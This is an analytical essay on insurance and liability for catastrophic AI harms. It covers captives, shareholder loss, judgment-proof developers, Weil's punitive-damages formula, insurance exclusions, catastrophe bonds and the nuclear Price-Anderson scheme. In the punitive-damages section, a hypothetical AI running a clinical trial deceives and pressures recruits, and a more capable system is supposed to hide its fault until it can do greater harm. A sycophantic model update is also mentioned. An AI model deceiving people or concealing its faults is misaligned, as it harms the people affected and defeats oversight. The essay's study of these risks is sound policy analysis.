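A captive doesn't transfer a risk out of the corporate group. If OpenAI's captive paid a $1 billion claim, OpenAI's shareholders would be $1 billion poorer, just as if OpenAI had paid it directly. A captive can buy reinsurance, but reinsurers worry about the same catastrophes as other insurers. A captive with too little money could also leave its parent exposed to a large claim.

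Even so, a captive can help victims by keeping money away from other creditors. Suppose Anthropic had put $20 billion of its $131 billion into a captive that covered the factory accident. That money would normally go first to claims under the captive's policy, so the victims would receive the $20 billion and then share the remaining $111 billion with the suppliers. They would get about $54 billion in total instead of $46 billion, even though Anthropic had raised no additional money.

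### How much of the risk do shareholders bear?

The best argument that someone already bears catastrophic AI risk is that shareholders do. If a provider has to pay $110 billion, its shareholders lose that amount, and unlike an injured bystander, they chose to invest. Anthropic's shareholders have also been given a long list of warnings.

Shareholders can bear a huge loss, as BP's did after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was largely self-insured, and it sold assets and suspended its dividend to help pay a bill it eventually put at about $65 billion. No private insurance market would have offered it nearly that much cover for one accident.

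BP could pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill because the rest of its business survived and drivers still bought petrol. An AI provider's value depends largely on the profits investors expect, and an accident that left it owing damages could also remove those profits. Financiers call this wrong-way risk, where the same event increases what a debtor owes and reduces its ability to pay.

A provider with a market value of $1 trillion could not pay victims directly out of that value. To raise $110 billion, it would have to sell new shares, and buyers would look at what the business was worth after the accident. If it was still worth $500 billion, they could provide the $110 billion in exchange for 22% of the company. If customers had left or a government had banned the model, and the business was worth only $50 billion, the provider could not raise enough however many shares it issued.

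The Californian utility PG&E is a less reassuring precedent than BP. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing more than $30 billion in liabilities from wildfires that its equipment had helped to start. The bankruptcy plan promised $13.5 billion to a trust for fire victims, half of it in PG&E shares, which made the victims part-owners of the company. The trust has paid about 70% of the value of approved claims. Most of PG&E's customers could not switch to another electricity grid, an advantage that no AI provider has.

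Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Shareholders in the $1 trillion provider could bear all of a $500 billion loss, but at most 5% of a $20 trillion loss, which is Trout and colleagues' estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. Once a possible loss exceeds the company's value, shareholders lose nothing more if it grows. The share price can therefore reflect the chance of a ruinous accident, but not how much harm it would do to other people.

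A provider that wanted to set money aside for the risk could estimate the cost. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, but suppose the provider thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay $110 billion. The expected loss is $1.1 billion a year. Keeping the full $110 billion available would cost another $6.6 billion a year at the 6% capital charge used in the earlier examples. The total of $7.7 billion is about 11% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Most of that is the cost of holding the capital, which would tie up money that investors supplied for growth.

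A company that reports no such reserve may still have set money aside for a catastrophe. US accounting rules let a company record a liability only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. A catastrophe that has not happened meets neither test. The company could still keep extra cash or fund a captive insurer, but readers of its accounts might not be able to tell this money from money it planned to spend on data centres.

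### Bills that would shield developers

A legislature can also leave nobody obliged to pay for a loss by removing the liability. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect the developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, when someone uses a model to create a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, or when a model acts on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

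Under these terms, a careless developer could owe damages to 50 people injured in an attack but nothing to 500 people injured in a worse one. Even a company with $131 billion might pay nothing, and the injured would have to look for someone else to sue. The criminal who built the weapon would still be liable but probably wouldn't have much money.

One argument for some protection is that a developer cannot control everyone who uses its model, and open-ended liability for other people's crimes might stop it from releasing useful systems. In return, the bill would require developers to publish their safety practices. But publishing them would not pay victims' hospital bills, and the bill would not require developers to buy insurance or contribute to a fund. The bill would not affect the $200 billion tax error, because that error involves neither a weapon nor a crime.

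The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, concerns everyday errors more than mass harm. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI to serve clients, if the developers publish specified information about their models. The pedestrian under the canopy could then usually claim only from the engineering firm. The AI LEAD Act would instead expand developers' liability.

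### The taxpayer

Governments often pay for disasters without promising to beforehand. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, the United States enacted a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund for the injured and the families of the dead. The fund paid out about $7 billion, and people who accepted its money generally gave up their right to sue the airlines. Taxpayers thus compensated victims in place of airlines that might not have been able to meet their liability.

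In a November 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, though he did not expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear power. His prediction does not commit governments to help in a crisis. Victims cannot sue for relief that a legislature has not yet approved, and politicians may help the victims of a dramatic attack more readily than 20 million customers with wrong tax returns.

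The public would bear some of the loss without any vote. Businesses can generally deduct losses from their taxable profits. If the customers in the accounting example were profitable US companies and deducted all their $106 billion in uncompensated losses at the federal rate of 21%, they would pay about $22 billion less in tax. Public health care and disability benefits would also cover part of the cost of injuries.

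The rest would depend on politics at the time. Replacing all the customers' uncompensated losses would cost about 15 times as much as the September 11 fund paid out. An insurer covering the same risk would have collected premiums for years and could have inspected the provider's systems. A government that steps in afterwards has done neither, and it has to borrow or raise taxes on people who had no part in the accident.

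## Does a risk that cannot be transferred make developers more careful?

Insurers will not cover most catastrophic AI losses, so developers must pay whatever share of those losses the law holds them liable for. On the simplest view, this should make developers careful, because moral hazard arises only when somebody else will pay. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that companies feel freer to take risks when they do not bear the cost of the harm they cause.

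A risk that cannot be transferred makes a developer more careful if the developer can afford the loss. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets faces a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. A precaution that cuts the chance to 0.2% saves the company an average of $8 million a year, and saves society the same amount. The company will therefore buy the precaution if it costs less than $8 million a year. This reasoning fails when the loss exceeds the company's assets.

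### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this failure in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company can't pay more than it has. If it has assets A and an accident would cause a loss L, it will choose the spending on care, x, that minimises:

x + p(x) × (the smaller of L and A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × L. The two formulas are the same unless L exceeds A, in which case the company ignores the excess.

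Suppose $500 million of care cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.2%.

| | Society | Company with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Saving | $8 billion | $400 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $500 million | $500 million |
| Worth buying? | Yes | No |

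Only a company with more than $62.5 billion to lose would buy the protection. A company with $50 billion would still pay $300 million for it, so being judgment-proof does not make a company indifferent to accidents. But the smaller company gains nothing from making a disaster smaller. If spending $10 million on precautions would halve the loss to $500 billion, the company would still lose its entire $50 billion.

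Care is a little cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt, because victims can no longer collect the money it spends on care. Trout notes that this effect matters little for rare disasters. In the example, it is worth only $1 million.

Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental damage. In one of them, a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, Boomhower also found that requiring insurance could improve outcomes.

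The choice of liability rule can reduce the problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence gives a company better incentives when a disaster could bankrupt it, because care can save it from liability altogether. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer with $5 billion of assets that could cause $200 billion of damage:

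| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic regime. If courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company would choose it, because it would cost $50 million and end the threat of liability, while the basic regime would cost $60 million. Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to encourage the comprehensive regime too. By these figures, though, a company required to spend $200 million on that regime would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy, unless it had more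 than about $30 billion of assets.

Weil prefers strict liability because courts usually ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

### Does the model fit frontier developers?

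Trout tested whether leading AI developers could pay a $20 billion award, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups probably could not. To Trout's surprise, this suggested that developers' inability to pay legal judgments was not the industry's main problem.

The test measures how much insurance could add to what developers can already pay. It doesn't show that they have enough at stake to prevent the worst disasters, because a company that can easily pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof for a loss of $1 trillion.

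Bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits, which the simple model leaves out. This is probably the strongest reason to trust an uninsured developer to protect itself. If investors value the company with $50 billion of assets at $350 billion, the precaution saves the owners $2.8 billion, so they should want it.

This reasoning assumes that the company judges the risk correctly. Suppose several developers have equally dangerous models, and the true chance of disaster is 1%. The developer most willing to release its model is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, and thinks the precaution would cut that to 0.02%, it expects the precaution to save only $280 million, so it will not spend $500 million on it.

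Trout lists other reasons why developers may take too little care. They are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profit. Each pays for its own safety research, but competitors can use the results. A serious accident could damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl damaged nuclear power, but each company would rather the others paid to prevent it. Managers often stay in a post for only a few years, so they may never face the consequences of neglecting a rare danger. Finally, a company that expects a government rescue has less reason to protect itself.

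More cash would not solve most of these problems. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $80 billion for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it helps explain why Trout looks to outside insurers.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent more harm than policyholders cause by taking less care. Insurers can test systems, set safety conditions, make policyholders bear part of each loss and charge less for safer behaviour. According to Trout, these measures can make insurance better than no insurance only where companies already take too little care. The size of the improvement depends on the kind of policyholder, risk, insurer and market.

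Suppose the law required the company with $50 billion of assets to carry another $20 billion of insurance against the $1 trillion disaster. If the premium equaled the expected payout, the insurance would cost $200 million a year without the precaution and $40 million with it. The precaution would therefore save the company $160 million in premiums and $400 million of its own expected losses. The total of $560 million is more than the precaution costs, so the company would now take it.

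Less insurance might not change the company's decision. Gabriel Weil says in an interview that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). With that much cover, the saving would be $480 million and the company would still decline. The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has would add only $2.4 million to the saving.

The company would not buy the $20 billion policy voluntarily. A $1 trillion loss would take all its assets with or without insurance, so the payout would help only the victims. Trout therefore thinks the benefit would be realised only if the law required companies to buy such insurance.

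The example also assumes that the premium falls when the company takes more care. If the insurer bases the premium on revenue alone, the precaution again saves the company only $400 million. When a policy covers a loss in full, a flat premium removes the company's financial incentive to prevent it. For example, a $60 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $15 billion loss from 1% to 0.2% saves an uninsured company an expected $120 million, but saves a fully insured one nothing.

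Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect AI insurers to charge flat premiums of this kind, because most cyber insurers did. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, and reward companies that used them. Instead, most insurers set prices by revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires that could miss important details, such as whether a company that used multi-factor authentication had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

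Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that cyber insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers' records often do not show which safeguards a company had when attackers got in, because lawyers feared that victims could use the information in court. Insurers also hesitate to inspect customers closely, because customers may switch to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI systems will be even harder to assess, although they expect insurers to do better with driverless cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count.

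In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies with cases where insurers did more. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC but completed the research before joining and without its funding.

| Field | What insurers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbag requirements | Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century |
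| Workplaces | Sent inspectors and safety engineers | Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 |
| Nuclear power | Inspected plants, rated their safety and accredited operators | Critical safety incidents fell by more than 90% |

Safety improved while insurers were involved, but these figures don't measure how much of the improvement insurers caused. Roads, cars and emergency medicine also got better, and nuclear plants had a demanding public regulator. New laws had made employers pay for workplace injuries, which gave them a reason to improve safety even without an insurer's advice.

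The cyber evidence has a similar weakness, because nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without insurance. Attackers adapt to new defences, so incidents could have risen even if insurers had helped. Still, CSIS, which wants more AI insurance, agrees that the cyber market matured without a way to verify policyholders' security.

Trout responds that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously and have largely agreed on some required protections. Crude pricing can also restrain a company, because a developer that doubles its use of AI agents may pay twice the premium. That would discourage rapid growth, but it wouldn't reward the company for making each agent safer.

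I think the cyber precedent is more convincing for ordinary deployers than for the largest developers. If an insurer spends 5% of each premium on inspection, the $14,500 premium in the earlier pool pays for $725 of work, which covers little more than reading a questionnaire. A $200 million premium would pay for $10 million of testing at a single developer. But few insurers want to sell such policies, and Trout agrees that they will not sell enough of them unless governments intervene.

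The two sides also agree that disclosure is valuable. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) likewise suggests that rules requiring better information about AI incidents could widen the range of risks insurers can price. Insurance also depends on liability, according to comments published as Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). If a law frees developers from paying for mass harm, their liability insurers don't have to pay for it either, so they have no reason to prevent it.

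### Weil's proposal: make developers pay for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a smaller harm in a way that revealed a much greater danger, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some become ill and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to behave this way, and a more capable system with the same fault might have hidden the fault until it could do far more damage.

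Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's award:

punitive award = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for courts to collect on, judged when the company trained or released the system.
- CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss of the ordinary, compensable kind expected from the system.
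- EP measures how closely the victim's injury tracks the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve that kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%.
- EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

For the developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, N is about $10 billion. Suppose its model also causes about one incident like the clinical trial each year, costing patients $50 million in total. A patient who lost $500,000 suffered 1% of that harm. If every injury tracks the catastrophic risk equally well, she receives $500,000 in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages for all the patients total $10 billion.

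If the $500 million precaution makes both the catastrophe and the smaller incidents five times rarer, the company can expect to pay a $10 billion award every five years instead of every year. This saves it an average of $8 billion a year, the same amount society saves, so it buys the precaution.

This works only if smaller incidents are common enough. Weil says that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With ten warnings, they could deal with harms only ten times as large. For the $1 trillion disaster and the company with $50 billion:

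| Warnings per catastrophe | Award needed for each warning | Most the company could pay | Average yearly saving in awards from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $400 million |

N is extremely hard to estimate. In the interview with Filan, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, about the figure US regulators use, the first risk adds $1 billion to N and the second, which would kill eight billion people, adds $80 billion. If the company's expert persuaded the jury that the chance of extinction was 1 in 100 million, the $80 billion would fall to $800 million.

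Weil expects opposing experts to argue over such numbers, and thinks inaccurate jury estimates are acceptable as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. That is fair, but a regulator can apply one estimate to every developer, while two juries could give awards that differ by a factor of a hundred for similar systems.

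US courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The $10 billion award is 200 times the patients' $50 million loss. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not simply set aside the constitutional limit.

Weil would apply punitive damages only to risks above what a developer can insure. The threshold would start low and rise if the developer proved it could buy more cover, which would reward developers for finding it. A company that could buy a $100 billion policy, for example, would owe punitive damages only for the risk above $100 billion. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. A start-up with $1 billion could therefore be unable to pay the damages for a $10 billion near miss, as well as for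 a catastrophe.

A developer could also save money by preventing the smaller incidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. If a cheap filter stopped the deception in clinical trials but left the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the company would avoid $10 billion a year in awards. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that courts should give the most weight to injuries closely tied to the catastrophic risk. This weighting helps only if some of those injuries still occur.

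Ramakrishnan worries more generally that liability discourages developers from investigating dangers, because the patients' lawyers could use an internal estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe as strong evidence against the developer.

Making developers pay for all expected harm can over-deter them, because they keep only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a model brings society $30 billion a year in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, while its developer earns $8 billion. Society gains $20 billion overall, but the developer would withdraw the model if it had to pay for all the expected harm. Weil replies that customers should be willing to pay higher prices if the benefits exceed the risks. That works for benefits that customers receive themselves, but less well for benefits to people who pay nothing, such as the users of a freely published medical discovery.

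Strict liability may also make people pay for insurance twice. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, summarised on LexBlog, points out that many accident victims already have health or other insurance. If companies must insure the same injuries, they pass the cost on through higher prices. Weil acknowledges that strict liability might also lead developers to move to countries with weaker liability rules.

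### Deployers that lose their cover

Insurance exclusions for AI affect deployers long before any catastrophe. A deployer that cannot insure an AI tool may delay using it or use it without cover.

Going without insurance makes some deployers more careful and others less careful. Suppose an engineering firm can pay $30,000 a year for a second check of its AI-reviewed drawings, and the check cuts the annual chance of an $8 million accident from 1% to 0.2%. The check is worth $64,000 a year to society. The table shows what it saves the firm, with and without a $5 million liability policy.

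| Firm's own assets | Insured, and the premium reflects the check | Insured at a flat premium | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $56,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $1 billion | $64,000 | $24,000 | $64,000 |

A rich firm whose premium is the same whether or not it runs a safety check will skip the check while it is insured and start paying for it when an exclusion removes the cover. A small firm whose insurer had rewarded the check will stop running it when the cover is removed. Exclusions therefore reduce safety most where insurers were already good at encouraging it and deployers have little money of their own.

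CSIS argues that an activity is effectively prohibited for many American businesses if they cannot insure it. Its example is the sanctions that cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so ships stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply.

The tanker example shows that missing insurance can have a strong effect when someone checks for it at the dock. AI has no universal checkpoint like this, but CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the right insurance. Exclusions could therefore matter most to small firms selling AI-based services to large, cautious customers.

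Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. The survey didn't measure concern about insurance, and some of those leaders would presumably have slowed down even with full cover. According to the same paper, business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Most of that growth came before the standard US exclusions took effect in January 2026, so it doesn't show whether exclusions slow adoption. CSIS's forecast that they will is plausible but unconfirmed.

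Slower adoption prevents accidents if the AI tool misses faults that engineers would catch, but it causes accidents if the tool catches faults that engineers miss. The firms most likely to wait for insurance are probably also more cautious, so their delay would leave a larger share of early use to less cautious firms.

### When terrorism cover disappeared

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. A company planning an office tower could lose its loan if it couldn't get the cover its bank required, even if the building was an unlikely target. Trout writes that construction and aviation were at a standstill, so the government had to provide insurance or reinsurance at subsidised rates.

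The episode is good evidence that an insurance withdrawal can harm businesses the disaster never touched, but it does not show how large that harm was. The $32.5 billion is a measured loss to insurers, and neither Trout nor Trout and colleagues measure how much economic activity stopped because cover was missing. Activity also fell because the government closed US airspace immediately after the attacks, many passengers then stayed away, and the economy was already in recession.

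Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster could cost the US economy trillions of dollars. They expect a sudden loss of insurance to deepen the resulting slump, but their total, too, is not an estimate of what a lack of insurance would cost.

So far, AI exclusions have spread more gradually than terrorism exclusions did. CSIS reports that AIG, one of the largest US insurers, obtained permission to use an AI exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. After a major AI accident, insurers with approved wording could quickly change their plans and add the exclusion as each policy came up for renewal. A business renewing the following month might lose its AI cover almost at once, while a competitor with ten months left would have time to prepare.

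## Could pools, bonds, liability rules or the state take what insurers cannot?

Nuclear accidents, terrorism and hurricanes can cost more than one insurer could pay, yet governments and industries have found ways to cover at least part of the losses from each. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements that might do the same for the failure of a widely used AI model, taking them in the order they expect the arrangements to appear.

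| Arrangement | How it would help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Indemnities from model providers | The provider pays for some copyright claims | Many customers can still suffer losses at once |
| 2. A second model provider | Fewer policyholders fail together | The backup may be untested |
| 3. Group captive or mutual | Members bear routine losses together and buy cover for larger ones | One failure may hit every member |
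| 4. Reinsurance pool | Insurers share losses across the market | It is hard to define which policies belong in it |
| 5. Catastrophe bond | Investors outside the insurance industry supply money | Nobody has agreed on a measurement that would trigger payment |
| 6. Government backstop | The state pays what private capital cannot | It creates the strongest temptation to take less care, and it needs a law |

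Companies already use the first two, but neither pays for the losses when a thousand deployers rely on the same wrong answer. Leung and colleagues found that none of the other four was in place for shared-model failures in June 2026. They think insurers and governments have too little incident data to design them and have not yet seen a loss big enough to make them act. Later that summer, Trout and colleagues and CSIS still described such arrangements as proposals.

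China has come closest to an exception. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, with pilot zones around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. CSIS's description of the plan does not give the size of the reserve.

### Insurers that belong to their policyholders

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A group captive works in much the same way for a small group of companies. Trout and colleagues suggest one for the developers of the most advanced models, who would insure each other against catastrophes.

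Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $10 billion loss. A developer on its own needs $10 billion in capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. A mutual of all five needs the same amount, because two of these losses would fall in the same year only about once in a thousand years. Each member contributes $2 billion, so at a 6% capital charge its yearly cost of capital falls from $600 million to $120 million.

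The saving disappears if all the developers have losses at the same time. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that a weakness shared by all five models would cost each developer $10 billion. The mutual would need $50 billion, as much as the five would need separately.

A mutual might also make its members safer. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) belongs to the companies that run American nuclear plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators began to require insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of this cover. NEIL is the only company that provides it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

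NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The institute has this power partly because a plant cannot operate without the insurance and has nowhere else to buy it. AI developers face no such requirement, so a developer that disliked a mutual's rules could leave. Trout therefore recommends a legal mandate, limited to catastrophic risks, that would push developers towards a single specialised insurer or mutual. The mandate would not let a developer comply by using a captive that it alone owned, because no outsider would then have money at stake in the developer's safety.

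NEIL's cleanup insurance pays for work at its members' own sites, but a mutual insurer for AI developers would have to cover harm to third parties, which is harder to predict and can be much larger.

Deployers could form groups too. Leung and colleagues think this is plausible in sectors where companies have similar AI risks. Hospitals, for example, could share the cost of routine AI claims and buy reinsurance for the rest. But hospitals that use AI for the same work are also more likely to suffer the same failure.

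### Reinsurance pools

In a reinsurance pool, insurers pass part of a risk to a common fund and share the losses. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after a Provisional IRA bombing campaign drove reinsurers out of terrorism cover. CSIS notes that Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018.

A pool works well when a disaster hits only a few members. If an AI failure costs one specialist insurer $5 billion, 50 equal members pay $100 million each. But if the failure costs every member $5 billion, each has to pay in as much as it takes out.

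The pool also needs a rule about which policies belong in it, because AI can play some part in almost any claim, from a car crash to a libel suit. If insurers could choose, they would send the pool their riskiest policies and keep the rest, so the pool would probably have to require them to put in all their AI risks or none.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond brings in money from investors. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against a major AI failure. Investors put $100 million into a trust for three years, and the insurer pays them perhaps 10% a year on top of the interest the trust earns. If the failure happens, the insurer takes the $100 million to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

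The insurer need not worry whether the investors can pay, because the money is already in the trust. But this makes the protection expensive, since each dollar in the trust backs only one risk, while a reinsurer can use the same dollar to back several risks that are unlikely to happen together. Trout and colleagues report that these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

The bond also has to state exactly when the insurer gets the money. An AI bond might pay out after an outage, after a model is withdrawn, or once insurance claims reach a certain total. Leung and colleagues think such bonds don't exist yet because none of these triggers is sure to match insurers' losses, a problem called basis risk.

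A bond triggered by outages could track losses poorly. No insurance catastrophe is recorded on any of the 39 days of heavy complaints about Claude in early 2026, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o caused no outage. A bond triggered by total claims would follow losses more closely, but somebody would have to decide which claims the failure had caused, and lawsuits over bad advice could continue long after the bond's three years ended.

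Some researchers hope that the price of AI catastrophe bonds would show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Someone would still have to examine the system before investors could price the bond sensibly.

AI bonds would also be less attractive than hurricane bonds because an AI disaster could move the whole stock market, which a hurricane rarely does. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. Investors could therefore lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time, and they would want a higher return for taking that risk.

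### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for nuclear accidents

Most plans for AI catastrophes borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. When Congress passed it in 1957, insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised another $500 million. Payments from the industry have since replaced that promise for large reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the current scheme, which runs until the end of 2065:

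1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer can provide about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, the owners can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
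4. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has committed itself to decide whether victims need further relief.

| Damage to the public | Site's insurance pays | Reactor owners pay | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| $8 billion | $500 million | $7.5 billion ($79 million per reactor) | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) | $33.7 billion |

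Congress has promised only to consider covering the last layer, which Trout and colleagues describe as the government's. Victims of the $50 billion accident would have no automatic right to the remaining $33.7 billion.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the second layer a form of industry self-insurance. Owners pay only after an accident and, according to the American Nuclear Society, can pay in annual instalments. This keeps the scheme cheap because nobody has to hold $15 billion in reserve, which would cost $900 million a year at the 6% capital charge.

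Three Mile Island tested the insurance layer. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Altogether they paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The industry has never had to make the shared payments, so nobody knows how well that layer would work.

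### Ninety-five reactors and five developers

A shared layer of $15 billion costs nuclear operators up to $158 million per reactor, but if five AI developers split it equally, each would owe $3 billion. (Trout and colleagues put the nuclear layer at about $13 billion, or $137 million per reactor, which would be $2.6 billion per developer.) Alphabet could easily pay $3 billion, but a start-up might not survive it. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each.

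Those bills might also come due just as developers lose revenue, because an AI catastrophe could frighten customers away from all of them. By contrast, a nuclear plant can usually keep selling electricity after an accident somewhere else, although Japan and Germany shut plants after the Fukushima disaster.

A nuclear accident is also easier to define than an AI accident. It involves radiation and a licensed operator, and ordinary US property and liability policies exclude it, so there is little doubt about which insurance should pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison.

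### One liable company, up to a limit

In a paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes changing who is liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so victims could sue nobody else, but its total liability would be capped. The developer would also have to buy insurance.

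Exclusive liability lets insurers cover larger accidents with the same capital. Suppose a $10 billion accident could lead to lawsuits against a model provider, an application developer, a cloud company and a deployer. If each buys $10 billion of cover, insurers need capital to back $40 billion of policy limits, although the loss is only $10 billion. If victims can sue only the model provider, one $10 billion policy is enough.

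It would also remove part of the attribution problem. If the faulty ventilation agent filled a thousand office buildings with smoke, the victims would not need to work out whether the model's developer or the building managers had been careless. They would still have to show whose model was involved, which might be impossible if a criminal had used an open-weight model on a private computer.

Deployers might become less careful, though. A building manager whom nobody can sue has less reason to pay for a second air-quality sensor. Trout answers that developers can usually prevent more of the harm than deployers can, especially as models act more independently. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability normally decides only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still try to recover money from a careless deployer. That would give the manager a reason to buy the sensor, but the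 parties would again have to argue over what caused the accident and would again need a second insurance policy.

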